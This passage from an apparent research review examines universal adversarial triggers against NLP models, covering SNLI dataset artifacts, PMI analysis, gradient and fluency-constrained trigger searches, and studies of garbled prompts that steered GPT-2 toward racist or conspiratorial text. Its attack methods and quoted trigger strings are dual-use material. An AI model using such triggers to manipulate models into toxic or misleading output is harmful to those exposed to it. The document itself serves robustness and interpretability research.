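A trigger leaves the original text intact, so the question is whether the added words change the correct label. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is obviously unnatural, but it expresses no opinion of a film, and Wallace and colleagues had barred sentiment words from the search. A reader would ignore it and give the review the same label. Judging the GPT-2 trigger doesn't require a correct label, because racist output is a failure whatever the prompt.

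"Nobody" is more troublesome because it can change the meaning of the hypothesis. Given the sentence "A man is asleep on a train", the hypothesis "A man is asleep" is an entailment. Adding the trigger gives "nobody A man is asleep". A reader who treats the extra word as a slip will still choose entailment, but one who takes it as a clumsy denial will choose contradiction, as the models did. On the second reading, the models' near-total loss of accuracy on entailment examples is not a mistake.

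The neutral examples provide a way to test this objection. If a first sentence leaves a claim open, it also leaves the plain denial of that claim open. The sleeping man may or may not be going to work, so "The man is not going to work" is as neutral as "The man is going to work". If "nobody" simply negated each hypothesis, neutral examples should therefore have stayed neutral. Yet the word cut ESIM's accuracy on them from 84.62% to 0.53%, and DA's from 79.71% to 8.45%. ("Nobody" can deny more than "not" does, so a few labels might still change.)

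Words that don't negate anything also lowered accuracy. Placing "tv" in front of entailment hypotheses lowered DA's accuracy to 1.45%, "naked" lowered it to 3.77%, and "championship" lowered ESIM's to 0.83%. Negation can't explain these results. "Naked" or "championship" could be read as adding an unsupported detail that makes the hypothesis neutral, but only human labels for the altered pairs could show how many people read them that way.

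A broader defence is that triggers are meant to diagnose a model, not to imitate its users. Wallace and colleagues present them partly as a tool for analysis. Because a trigger stays the same while the inputs vary, its success shows how the model behaves across a whole dataset. This defence works well for the inference models. When one word makes a model give the same wrong label to more than 99% of entailment examples, the model evidently makes little use of how the two sentences relate, however odd the input.

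An attack success rate doesn't measure how often users will meet the failure, since users don't type "zoning tapping fiennes" before a review. Wallace and colleagues also describe a different use, in which an attacker plants a trigger in a web page or a fake news article. Natural wording then matters only if people, rather than just a program, will read the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise argue that the right criteria for word replacements depend on who the attack has to fool.

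### Language models as judges of meaning

Human ratings are too slow for a search that tries thousands of edits, so recent studies usually have a language model judge whether an edit keeps the meaning. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) define two questions as equivalent if each entails the other, and use a language model to test both directions. This check took too much computation to run at every step of some searches, so those searches used the similarity of sentence vectors instead and ran the language model check only at the end.

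In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), annotators judged 1,072 pairs of questions and agreed with an automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark. All these pairs had already passed the check, so the figures measure how rarely it accepted a bad paraphrase, not how often it rejected a good one. Faghih and colleagues made their filter stricter by keeping a paraphrase only if several language models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, all accepted it. This reduces the effect of any one model's errors, but a bad paraphrase can still pass if all the models make the same mistake.

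Even if only 2% or 3% of paraphrases change the meaning, those errors can matter, as with the 10% tolerance in the SEAR filter. A paraphrase with a different meaning is especially likely to change the model's answer and so be reported as a failure. Human checks of a random sample of paraphrases would not show how common these errors are among the reported failures.

Language models can be poor at noticing small changes of meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. The models kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as changes of register or layout. But when a small edit changed the correct verdict, according to human annotators, the models changed theirs only 31.9% of the time. They were better at noticing when a claim had become wider (for example, from one river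 basin to all basins) than when it had become stronger (from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves"). The models were rating claims rather than comparing paraphrases, and comparing paraphrases may be easier, but swaps such as "average" to "mediocre" are also small changes of strength.

A language model used as a judge may make some of the same errors as the models under test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that tests built from pairs of nearly identical sentences became easier for language models when a language model replaced the people who validated the pairs. If the same is true of checking whether a paraphrase preserves the original meaning, an automatic judge could discard some of the paraphrases that expose a model's weaknesses.

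## Do the rules point to patterns in the training data?

The one-word triggers seem to have misled the inference models in large part because of how people wrote the examples in SNLI.

### Writing habits in SNLI

The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses saw a photo caption and had to write three sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Many used the same shortcuts. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues noticed in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) that the false sentences often described someone as asleep. Most captions mention an activity, and sleep rules out nearly all of them. Workers also used words such as "nobody", "no" and "empty" to contradict the caption.

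The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues looked at the example given to workers, a caption about two dogs running through a field, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). The sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most typical of entailment in the dataset. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs show dogs.

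An accidental link of this kind between wording and label is called a dataset artifact. To measure how well artifacts predict the label, both groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Without the first sentence, such a classifier has nothing to infer from, so it should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier reached 67.0% on SNLI, and Poliak and colleagues' reached 69.0%. Poliak's group tested ten inference datasets and beat the most-common-label score on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses.

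Full models receive both sentences, so they could work without these clues. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second, and DA scored 92.4% and 69.4%. Both designs, which Wallace and colleagues later attacked, still did far better than chance on the second group, so they made some use of the first sentence.

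### Measuring the link between a word and a label

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The numerator is the share of examples that contain the word and have the label. The denominator is the share we would expect if the two were unrelated. A PMI of 0 means no link, and a positive value means the word appears with the label more often than expected.

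*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) gives the real counts for "nobody" in SNLI's training pairs, counting the word in either sentence. The table adds an invented rare word and assumes that the three labels are equally common, which is nearly true.

| | Contradiction | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with "nobody" | 2,368 | 13 | 2,381 |
| Pairs with a rare word (invented) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
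| All pairs | about 183,100 | about 366,200 | 549,367 |

For "nobody", p(word, label) is 2,368/549,367 = 0.00431. p(word) is 2,381/549,367 = 0.00433, and one third of that is 0.00144. The ratio of p(word, label) to that third is 2.98, and its natural logarithm is 1.09. The highest possible value with three equally common labels is log 3, or 1.10.

The rare word reaches that maximum with only five examples, which could easily be luck. Gururangan and colleagues avoided this problem by adding 100 to each word's count under each label. "Nobody" then has 2,468 contradictions out of 2,681 and a PMI of 1.02, while the rare word has 105 out of 305 and a PMI of 0.03.

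### Trigger words and PMI

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their PMI with each label, using the same smoothing, and looked up ten trigger words for each target label. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word with contradiction, and all ten contradiction words were in the top 3%. Eight of the ten neutral words were in the top 2%, including "winning", "vacation" and "favorite". But "adoptive" also worked as a neutral trigger and ranked only at the 27th percentile, so its own link with the label can't explain its success.

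They also ran the test in the other direction, taking words with a high PMI for contradiction and putting them in front of entailment hypotheses. The words "tv" and "naked" each cut DA's accuracy to below 4%, and "no" cut it to 2.26%. Choosing these words took only a table of word counts, with no search for triggers and no access to the model's gradients.

"Nobody" occurs in only about 0.4% of the training pairs, so a model gains little accuracy by learning that it signals contradiction. But an attacker can add the word to every input and make a model that learned this artifact fail on nearly all of them.

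### Why triggers rarely produce "entailment"

The search found words that turned entailment into contradiction or neutral, but none that reliably did the opposite. The five best words for contradiction examples raised the share that DA labelled neutral from 10% to between 29% and 36%, and lowered the share it labelled entailment from 5.1% to less than 3%.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with word overlap, where the hypothesis repeats words from the first sentence. Workers could write a true sentence quickly by deleting words from the caption. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the first sentence, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger can't create overlap, because each example has a different first sentence. If the added word is absent from that sentence, it lowers the proportion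 of shared words.

There is good evidence that models used this shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the first sentence. The correct label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261. About half of the exceptions have a negation only in the first sentence ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could handle them with another word-based shortcut.

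McCoy and colleagues then built a test set, HANS, from templates for sentence pairs with high word overlap. In half of the pairs, the first sentence does not entail the second, as with "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained on MNLI, including DA, ESIM and BERT, nearly always predicted "entailment". On pairs where that was wrong, most of their accuracy scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got no pairs right when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first.

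An edit that pushes these models towards entailment would therefore have to copy words from each first sentence. People could state this edit as an instruction but not as a fixed phrase, so the trigger search could not have found it.

### The harder case of SQuAD

SQuAD has no fixed set of labels, so Wallace and colleagues had to adapt PMI. They took the four tokens before and after each correct answer and measured how strongly each word was associated with each type of question. The word with the highest PMI before answers to "why" questions was "because", which also appears in the "why" trigger. But the same trigger contains "how", which never occurs in that position, and "known", which ranks at the 1st percentile.

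They then built triggers from PMI alone, choosing words at random from the ten highest-ranked and placing them around the planted answer. The table shows the best of twenty attempts for each question type, along with the results of their word-order and position tests. All figures are success rates against BiDAF. The searched triggers are the set built on two BiDAF networks.

| Question type | Planted answer alone | High-PMI words | Searched trigger | Searched, words shuffled (average) | Searched, words shuffled (best of ten) | Searched, at end of passage |
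|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

Except on "who" questions, the high-PMI words added at most three points to the result of the planted answer alone. Links between single words and question types therefore explain only a small part of these triggers' success. Shuffling the words made the "why" trigger almost useless, which wouldn't happen if each word contributed separately. For the other three types, at least one new order worked nearly as well as the original, so order matters, but more than one order can work. Links to neighbouring words can't explain the effect of position either, because the words next to the planted answer are the same at the end of the passage as at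 the beginning.

Earlier researchers had noticed that reading comprehension models often keep their answer when a question such as "when was the battle?" is shortened to "when?" In another, more revealing test, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word and added the triggers again. The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. BiDAF apparently picks a phrase of the right type, such as a person for "who", and often only the rest of the question keeps it from choosing the planted phrase.

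Matching by type can't be the whole explanation, though. Given only "who?", any person in the passage would be a reasonable answer, and many passages name several. The model still chose the planted name every time, so something about the surrounding words must have led it to favor that name. The training data could still be responsible despite the weak PMI result. PMI measures one word at a time, and a model could have learned from combinations of words, or from passages that contained only one phrase of the right type.

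### Explanations for replacement rules

Ribeiro and colleagues used the training data to explain two of their rules, but the evidence for the two explanations differs. The visual question-answering model failed when What NOUN became Which NOUN. Its training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", never "which". This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because models often handle wordings that weren't in their training data. BiDAF had the same weakness, but Ribeiro and colleagues gave no comparable evidence about SQuAD.

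Their other explanation is that color→colour fails because the data has an American bias. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by counting both spellings in the training questions.

Some of the sentiment rules look like links between words and labels, similar to those found in SNLI. In the published examples, movie→film turned negative predictions positive and film→movie turned positive ones negative, as would happen if "film" were more common in favourable training reviews. A PMI table for those reviews could test this, but Ribeiro and colleagues did not publish one. The rule this→that changed predictions in both directions, so a single link between "that" and one label can't explain it. The classifier also used pairs of neighbouring words, which might explain the rule.

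### Testing for a cause

A pattern can be strongly linked to a label in the training data without the model using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI and kept ten that were statistically tied to a label. They edited examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured whether BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, became less confident in the label tied to the pattern. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six.

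Neither model used one of the strongest patterns in the training data. When the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", the odds of contradiction are ten times as high as otherwise, but removing the pattern had no clear effect on either model. A PMI table alone would have suggested that the models used it. The edits are imperfect, since removing one pattern can change other features of the sentence.

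Tests of this sort show what a trained model uses, but not where it learned it. To show that the data caused a failure, researchers have to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the rule stops working. For color→colour, they could use the British spelling in half of the training questions that mention colour. If the American-data explanation is right, the rule's flip rate should fall more than it does after an unrelated change to the same number of questions. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained models on the outputs of their rules to fix the failures, but a successful fix doesn't prove that a lack of such examples caused them.

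In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested whether adding training examples could make BERT rely less on word overlap. They made new pairs by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences, so that the two sentences shared all their words but the first did not entail the second. Adding 1,215 of these pairs, less than 1% of the training set, raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on HANS pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the improvement depended on the content of the new examples.

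Accuracy also rose on sentence types that were not among the added examples, such as those with relative clauses. This suggests that BERT could already distinguish subjects from objects, but that training on MNLI had done little to make it use the distinction. Accuracy on passive sentences was still only 13%.

Word–label links have proved harder to remove. Serrano and colleagues weighted the SNLI training pairs to balance 3,866 words as evenly as possible across the three labels. They retrained RoBERTa on the weighted data, then compared its accuracy on test examples where a word had its usual label with its accuracy on examples where it did not. The evidence of bias was weaker but still very strong. Networks trained from scratch also showed bias, so earlier training on other text cannot be its only source.

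This result doesn't rule out the data as a cause either. The weights reduced the average imbalance by only about 30%, and they doubled the imbalance of a sample of two-word phrases, from which a model could relearn the same links. Weighting also can't add variety, so there are still only 13 exceptions for "nobody", however much weight they receive. A clean causal test is difficult because a change to one pattern in a text dataset usually alters others.

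### Artifacts in recent data and models

Language models now write some of the datasets that workers used to write, and their text has its own patterns. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the new datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly for contradictions.

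Building a dataset more carefully may avoid this. *SEA-NLI* (2026) is an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters scored 77 to 88 (F1) on it when given both sentences, but 21 to 29 when given the hypothesis alone, where chance is about 33. However, these were apparently general-purpose models not trained on the dataset, so they would not have learned its give-away words.

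Evidence about what current models use is less direct because none of these recent studies repeats the "nobody" attack on a leading model. Models trained on SNLI still pick up its artifacts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were again the main signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model. Training that gave less weight to such examples lowered the full model's agreement with that biased model only from 49.85% to 45.00%.

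Word overlap also still affects how larger models represent sentences internally. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared the vectors that Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several other models compute for sentences. A sentence was often closer to one that shared its words but not its meaning than to a paraphrase. Later layers and special training reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The study measured only distances between vectors, so the models may still answer inference questions correctly.

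*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) comes closest to testing current models on inference itself. It reports how models perform when all nouns or all verbs are removed from the examples. The table shows how much of its advantage over chance each model kept. ANLI is a harder dataset whose writers tried to mislead the models of the time.

| Model | MNLI without nouns | MNLI without verbs | ANLI without nouns | ANLI without verbs |
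|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 71% | 26% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 64% | 25% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 50% | 23% | 47% |

Without nouns, a reader often can't tell what the two sentences are about, yet GPT-4o kept more than half of its advantage on MNLI. It could have used artifacts, since words like "not" and "never" remain in the text. It could also have memorised test examples, or made legitimate inferences from the remaining words, as people might. The much lower figures on ANLI fit the first two explanations better, but ANLI examples are also harder in general. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the only system that did not follow the pattern.

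## Can people understand triggers that look like nonsense?

Some trigger words are easy to explain. The trigger for "why" questions contains "because", and "nobody" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI. Wallace and colleagues had no comparable explanation for the six tokens that made GPT-2 write racist text. Such a string might carry a meaning that only the model can use, or it might have no meaning and work by accident. People may also be able to understand more of it than its odd spelling suggests.

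### What GPT-2 triggers contain

In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, Heidenreich and Williams (2021) repeated the GPT-2 search on four other subjects: vaccination, climate change, the claim that the Earth is flat, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each subject, they wrote three sets of target sentences (for, against and mixed) and found 50 triggers per set. They had GPT-2 continue each trigger 20 times and labelled the outputs by subject and stance.

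Success depended heavily on the subject. For vaccination and climate change, on average, 73% to 88% of the continuations were on topic, depending on the target sentences. The averages were 17% to 50% for PizzaGate and 6% to 19% for the flat Earth, although the best single triggers did far better.

Stance was harder to control. Climate triggers mostly led to text saying that humans cause climate change, and vaccination triggers mostly led to text against vaccines, even when the target sentences took the opposite view. The triggers apparently introduced a subject, and GPT-2's text then tended toward one stance on it.

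The most frequent tokens in the flat-Earth triggers included "Illuminati", "Hitler" and "WTC" (probably the World Trade Center), along with fragments such as "fff". Heidenreich and Williams suggest that the names appear because talk of a flat Earth often comes with other conspiracy theories. They could not explain the fragments and left open whether certain tokens act as "attractors" that many triggers share.

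Counting tokens does not show which of them had any effect, and recognisable words do not show whether a trigger works. The string "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally==" made GPT-2 write about the shape of the Earth, while "Earth theoristsrenheit relativitycean logic" led to passages about gravity and Einstein. Both contain words related to the subject, and a reader would struggle to guess which one succeeded.

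Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, altered the racist GPT-2 string, which ends in a word for a racial group. When they removed its words one by one from the left, racist output became rarer with each removal. They also tried the string's four words in all 24 possible orders. Five of the six orders ending in the racial word produced coherent racist text, compared with only one of the other 18.

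They then replaced the last word with names of other racial and religious groups, which led to abusive text about those groups. Nationalities had the same effect, even though the target sentences contained none. When they tried 100 random English words in the same place, only five led to problematic text. The garbled part of the trigger seems to set a hostile tone, and the last word seems to supply the subject. This evidence comes from a single trigger, and others may not divide this way.

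### The geometric hypothesis

Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Subhash and colleagues proposed that a trigger's vector lies in the same region as that of its target text. If so, GPT-2 would continue the garbled trigger much as it would continue a readable racist sentence.

To test this, they compared four versions of the trigger with nine groups of sentences, including the target sentences, other racist sentences, friendly sentences about racial groups, and sentences about climate change. They averaged the vectors from GPT-2's last layer over each text, then reduced the number of dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. With either three or 250 dimensions, the triggers were on average closest to the target sentences and the other racist text.

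One reason for caution is that UMAP can distort distances, as Subhash and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that the flat-Earth trigger and the anti-vaccination trigger they tested lay close to their target sentences but also to sentences with the opposite meaning. The triggers' positions therefore reflected their subject but not their stance, which fits what Heidenreich and Williams found.

Another problem is that the last layer is where the model forms its predictions, so two texts that lead to similar continuations should have fairly similar vectors there, whatever the reason. The closeness may therefore show only that the trigger works.

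Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) provide some support for this objection in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They studied garbled prompts that have nearly the same effect as a given natural prompt, using 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every layer, they measured how much the model's predictions for the two prompts differed. In the models trained to follow instructions, the predictions started similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again only in the last few. A garbled prompt and a natural one can evidently produce the same output through different internal processing.

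### Taking machine-made prompts apart

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of what the individual tokens do. It covers six open models, but most of the reported results are for Pythia-6.9B.

The researchers first had the model continue passages from Wikipedia and discarded any continuation that closely matched the original article, because the model might have memorised it. For each remaining continuation, a gradient search looked for ten tokens that would make the model produce exactly that text. The search found 208 garbled prompts. Each is used on its own and produces one particular text, so it is not a universal trigger. But the string that made GPT-2 write racist text also worked without any other input, and the search for triggers chooses tokens in much the same way.

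One natural prompt ended with the words "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote" and an opening quotation mark. The model continued, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The search found a garbled prompt for the same sentence. This prompt included "pulls", "proper", "Ryan", "SP 184", "critics" and "embry", and also ended with a quotation mark.

Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned each prompt by removing one token at a time, keeping a removal only if the continuation stayed exactly the same. They stopped when every further removal changed the output. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. In the film example, "proper" and "SP 184" were among the tokens that had no effect. For the other five models, they could shorten between 27% and 86% of the prompts.

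Useless tokens are probably a by-product of the search, which has to fill exactly ten places even when fewer would work. They also make the prompts look stranger than necessary. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and similar material made up 46.6% of the removed tokens, compared with 24.1% of those that remained.

The last token was almost never removable, and it was often the easiest to understand. An opening quotation mark naturally comes before a quoted review, and a prompt ending in "where" led to "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London". To check this more broadly, the researchers looked up pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile, Pythia's training data. Most pairs inside the garbled prompts never occurred there, but pairs made of a prompt's last token and its continuation's first token were about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

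The researchers next took the shortened prompts and replaced one token at a time, trying each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average was 303 substitutes per token, but half of the tokens had 15 or fewer.

Fillers and keywords differ in how many words can replace them without changing the output. Many words can replace a filler, often ones with unrelated meanings, but deleting it changes the output. Few words can replace a keyword, and they tend to be related to it, though often loosely. For example, "Iran" could replace "Tehran", and "then" could replace "before".

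| Kind of token | Effect of removing it | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Almost always changes the output | Almost always changes the output |
| Removable token | None | Not tested, since pruning came first |
| Filler | Changes the output | None for many substitutes, including unrelated ones |
| Keyword | Changes the output | None for a few substitutes, usually related ones |

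Some replacements changed the continuation in a way that made sense. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one garbled prompt, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". Such clear cases are not typical. About 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. In 59% of these cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one, compared with 48% for the original token. This suggests that the model has a weak tendency to combine the meanings of separate tokens.

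The prompts are also more than lists of keywords, because the order of their tokens matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens except the last, expecting little effect, the average overlap with the original continuation was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap may be this low partly because shuffling splits up words that consist of several tokens.

### How much people could recognise

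The four researchers also tested whether people can tell which tokens matter. Acting as the expert readers themselves, they read each garbled prompt with its continuation and marked individual tokens as important or unimportant. The tokens they marked important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so their intuition matched the replacement test fairly well. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed in 63.3% of cases, compared with the 12.5% expected from coin tosses.

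But they could see the output. Once a reader knows that the model wrote about a film, "critics" is an obvious candidate. They did not try to predict the output from the prompt alone, which would be a much harder test of understanding. They also knew the purpose of the experiment, and outside readers might have done worse.

The same tests on natural prompts gave similar results. The researchers could shorten more than 99.5% of the Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and on average they removed 61% of the tokens. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued "of which would come from the Treasury". The model gave the same continuation without "the Government for", although the cut made the passage ungrammatical. Natural prompts also contained fillers and keywords, and their last tokens were even harder to remove than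 those of the garbled prompts.

The garbled prompts seem to rely on ordinary features of how these models process text. People find them hard to read partly because they expect every word to fit into a sentence, while the models can produce the same output from a few suitable words and a good last token. The evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters, one search algorithm and harmless continuations, so it doesn't directly show how an attack on a current chatbot works.

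### Later evidence from 2025

Melamed and colleagues also removed tokens one at a time and found that one token usually had far more influence than the rest. To avoid word fragments, they used whole words as tokens and trained a small model on children's stories. A natural prompt for this model was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its garbled counterpart began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ended in "dancers" and a full stop. In both prompts, removing the full stop changed the model's predictions most.

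Their results differ from those of Rakotonirina and colleagues in that a simple classifier could reliably tell garbled prompts from natural ones by the model's internal activity, even using only a few of the available values. Removing a word may thus affect garbled and natural prompts similarly even though they produce different patterns inside the model. The garbled prompts also contained more tokens that were rare in the training data, which may partly explain the different patterns.

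In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that a garbled string can carry detailed information. They shuffled the words of a sentence, inserted special characters, and then searched for replacement tokens that helped two small models recover the original sentence. This turned "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" into a jumble of code, word fragments and foreign words.

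They then gave these strings to other models, along with questions in plain English. Some of the strings described invented people or companies, so the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4o answered 88% of these questions correctly from the garbled text, 98% from the original text, and 61% from only the shuffled words and special characters. On simple mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 53%, 95% and 25%. The search therefore added something useful beyond the original words.

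Even so, the strings kept many of those words, and a patient reader could find "stock", "20%" and parts of "GoldMine" in the example. Duan and colleagues' search also rewarded strings that preserved a meaning. A trigger search rewards only the effect on the output, so the triggers it finds needn't contain a hidden message.

### Searches that return natural text

Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, use a formula to explain why ordinary searches return garbled text. Let q be a prompt and a the desired answer. A standard search minimises −log P(a|q), which depends only on how probable the answer is after the prompt. The formula can also take account of how probable the prompt itself is:

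−log P(a|q) − log P(q)

Garbled strings have a very low P(q), so the second term penalises them heavily. There are far more garbled strings than fluent ones, so without this term the search has little chance of producing a sentence.

When Tezoh and colleagues added the extra term to a gradient search that began with random tokens, the results were still mostly gibberish. Their method instead starts with a fluent question from a model trained to write questions from answers. It then proposes small edits and accepts or rejects each one at random, favouring edits that improve the total. For the answer "Roger Federer", it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". For 329 of 371 answers, a language model rated this method's question the most plausible of those from four methods. The attacked model, a small Llama, was slightly less confident in the desired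 answer after the generated questions than after the real ones.

Song and colleagues had already searched for natural triggers, using a program trained to write English that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. The search changes the numbers in the direction that increases the classifier's error, rather than swapping words. It keeps the numbers close to their starting values because large changes lead to bad English. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the phrase that best combined attack success and fluency. Like Wallace and colleagues, they excluded sentiment words.

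The table compares their triggers with those from the original search. Every trigger has eight words. The figures are the classifier's accuracy on examples with the given label.

| Task and correct label | No trigger | Original search | Natural trigger | Text of natural trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, positive | 89.0% | 15.5% | 27.0% | the accident forced the empty windows shut down |
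| Sentiment, negative | 82.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents |
| Inference, entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | some black women taking the photo last month |
| Inference, neutral | 86.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% | the man drowned in hospital and died in |
| Inference, contradiction | 79.8% | 23.0% | 26.8% | they are helping for training achievement for a |

The natural triggers were somewhat weaker, but most still did great damage. When online workers compared two triggers, they found the one from Song and colleagues more natural in 77.8% of judgements and the original kind more natural in 10.9%. With a normal input attached, the figures were 61.2% and 21.7%. When workers judged single texts, they called 44.3% of those with the new triggers natural, compared with 22.8% for the original kind and 83.1% for real text. The new triggers are therefore more natural than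 the original kind but less natural than real text, as the examples in the table confirm.

A fluent trigger may change an example's correct label, which these ratings don't measure. Unlike "zoning tapping fiennes", the phrase "some black women taking the photo last month" adds a claim, which could turn an entailment pair into a neutral one. If so, some of the answers counted as errors in the classifier's 0% accuracy on entailment examples might be correct.

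*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original word-by-word search but adds two filters. The first accepts only three-word phrases with common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun. The second uses GPT-2 to calculate a phrase's perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the text poorly. The search subtracts a small multiple of the perplexity from the classifier's error and looks for the phrase with the highest result.

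With this method, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91% to about 4%, compared with 8.6% for the search without the filters. On negative reviews it fell from 89% to 12%, compared with 9% without them. Requiring readable text therefore seems to have weakened the attack little, if at all. But one of the triggers for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and one for negative reviews was "wondrously radiant vitality". Both express strong opinions, so a person might also change the label. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not exclude sentiment words and collected no human ratings. In the same experiments, adding "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 38%.

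### Readable is not the same as explained

A fluent trigger is easier to remember and repeat, and human readers may be less likely to notice it. But people may still not know why it works. Song and colleagues found that "combined energy efficiency" reduced a classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews to about 20%. Every word is familiar, but it isn't clear from the phrase why it would make a classifier label a negative review as positive. Perhaps "efficiency" occurs mostly in favourable reviews, or perhaps the effect depends on all three words together.

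A fluent phrase can even mislead readers, who may make up a story about why it works. "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" pushes reviews towards the negative label, seemingly because it sounds gloomy, but the classifier might be reacting mainly to "empty", or to a pair of words that no reader would pick out. Readers could easily make this mistake, since more than half of the words in the Wikipedia prompts had no effect on the output.

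In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence that a fluent prompt can have an effect its wording doesn't explain. They had a language model write instructions about tone, rituals or invented characters, and rejected any that mentioned the task or gave advice on solving it. They tested 24 instructions, kept the best five, asked for variations and repeated the process. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy with the resulting instructions, 59.8% with a standard request to reason step by step, and 68.0% with instructions that another program had optimised for each task. For the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, the unrelated instructions were no better than the step-by-step request.

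Similar searches found instructions that made models give wrong answers or choose the first option, usually more often than a direct command did. These instructions were somewhat related to their purpose, because the model that wrote them had received hints such as "themes of primacy" for the first option. People can read all of these instructions and still not learn why one works better than another.

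The racist GPT-2 string, by contrast, is nearly unreadable, but the experiments of Subhash and colleagues let researchers predict its effect. If its last word names a group of people, the model is likely to produce abuse about that group, even if the search never targeted it. Anyone can test this with a new name. Reading "combined energy efficiency" doesn't allow a similar prediction. Researchers would need to remove and replace its words, as they did with the garbled prompts.

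## Do the same rules work on other models?

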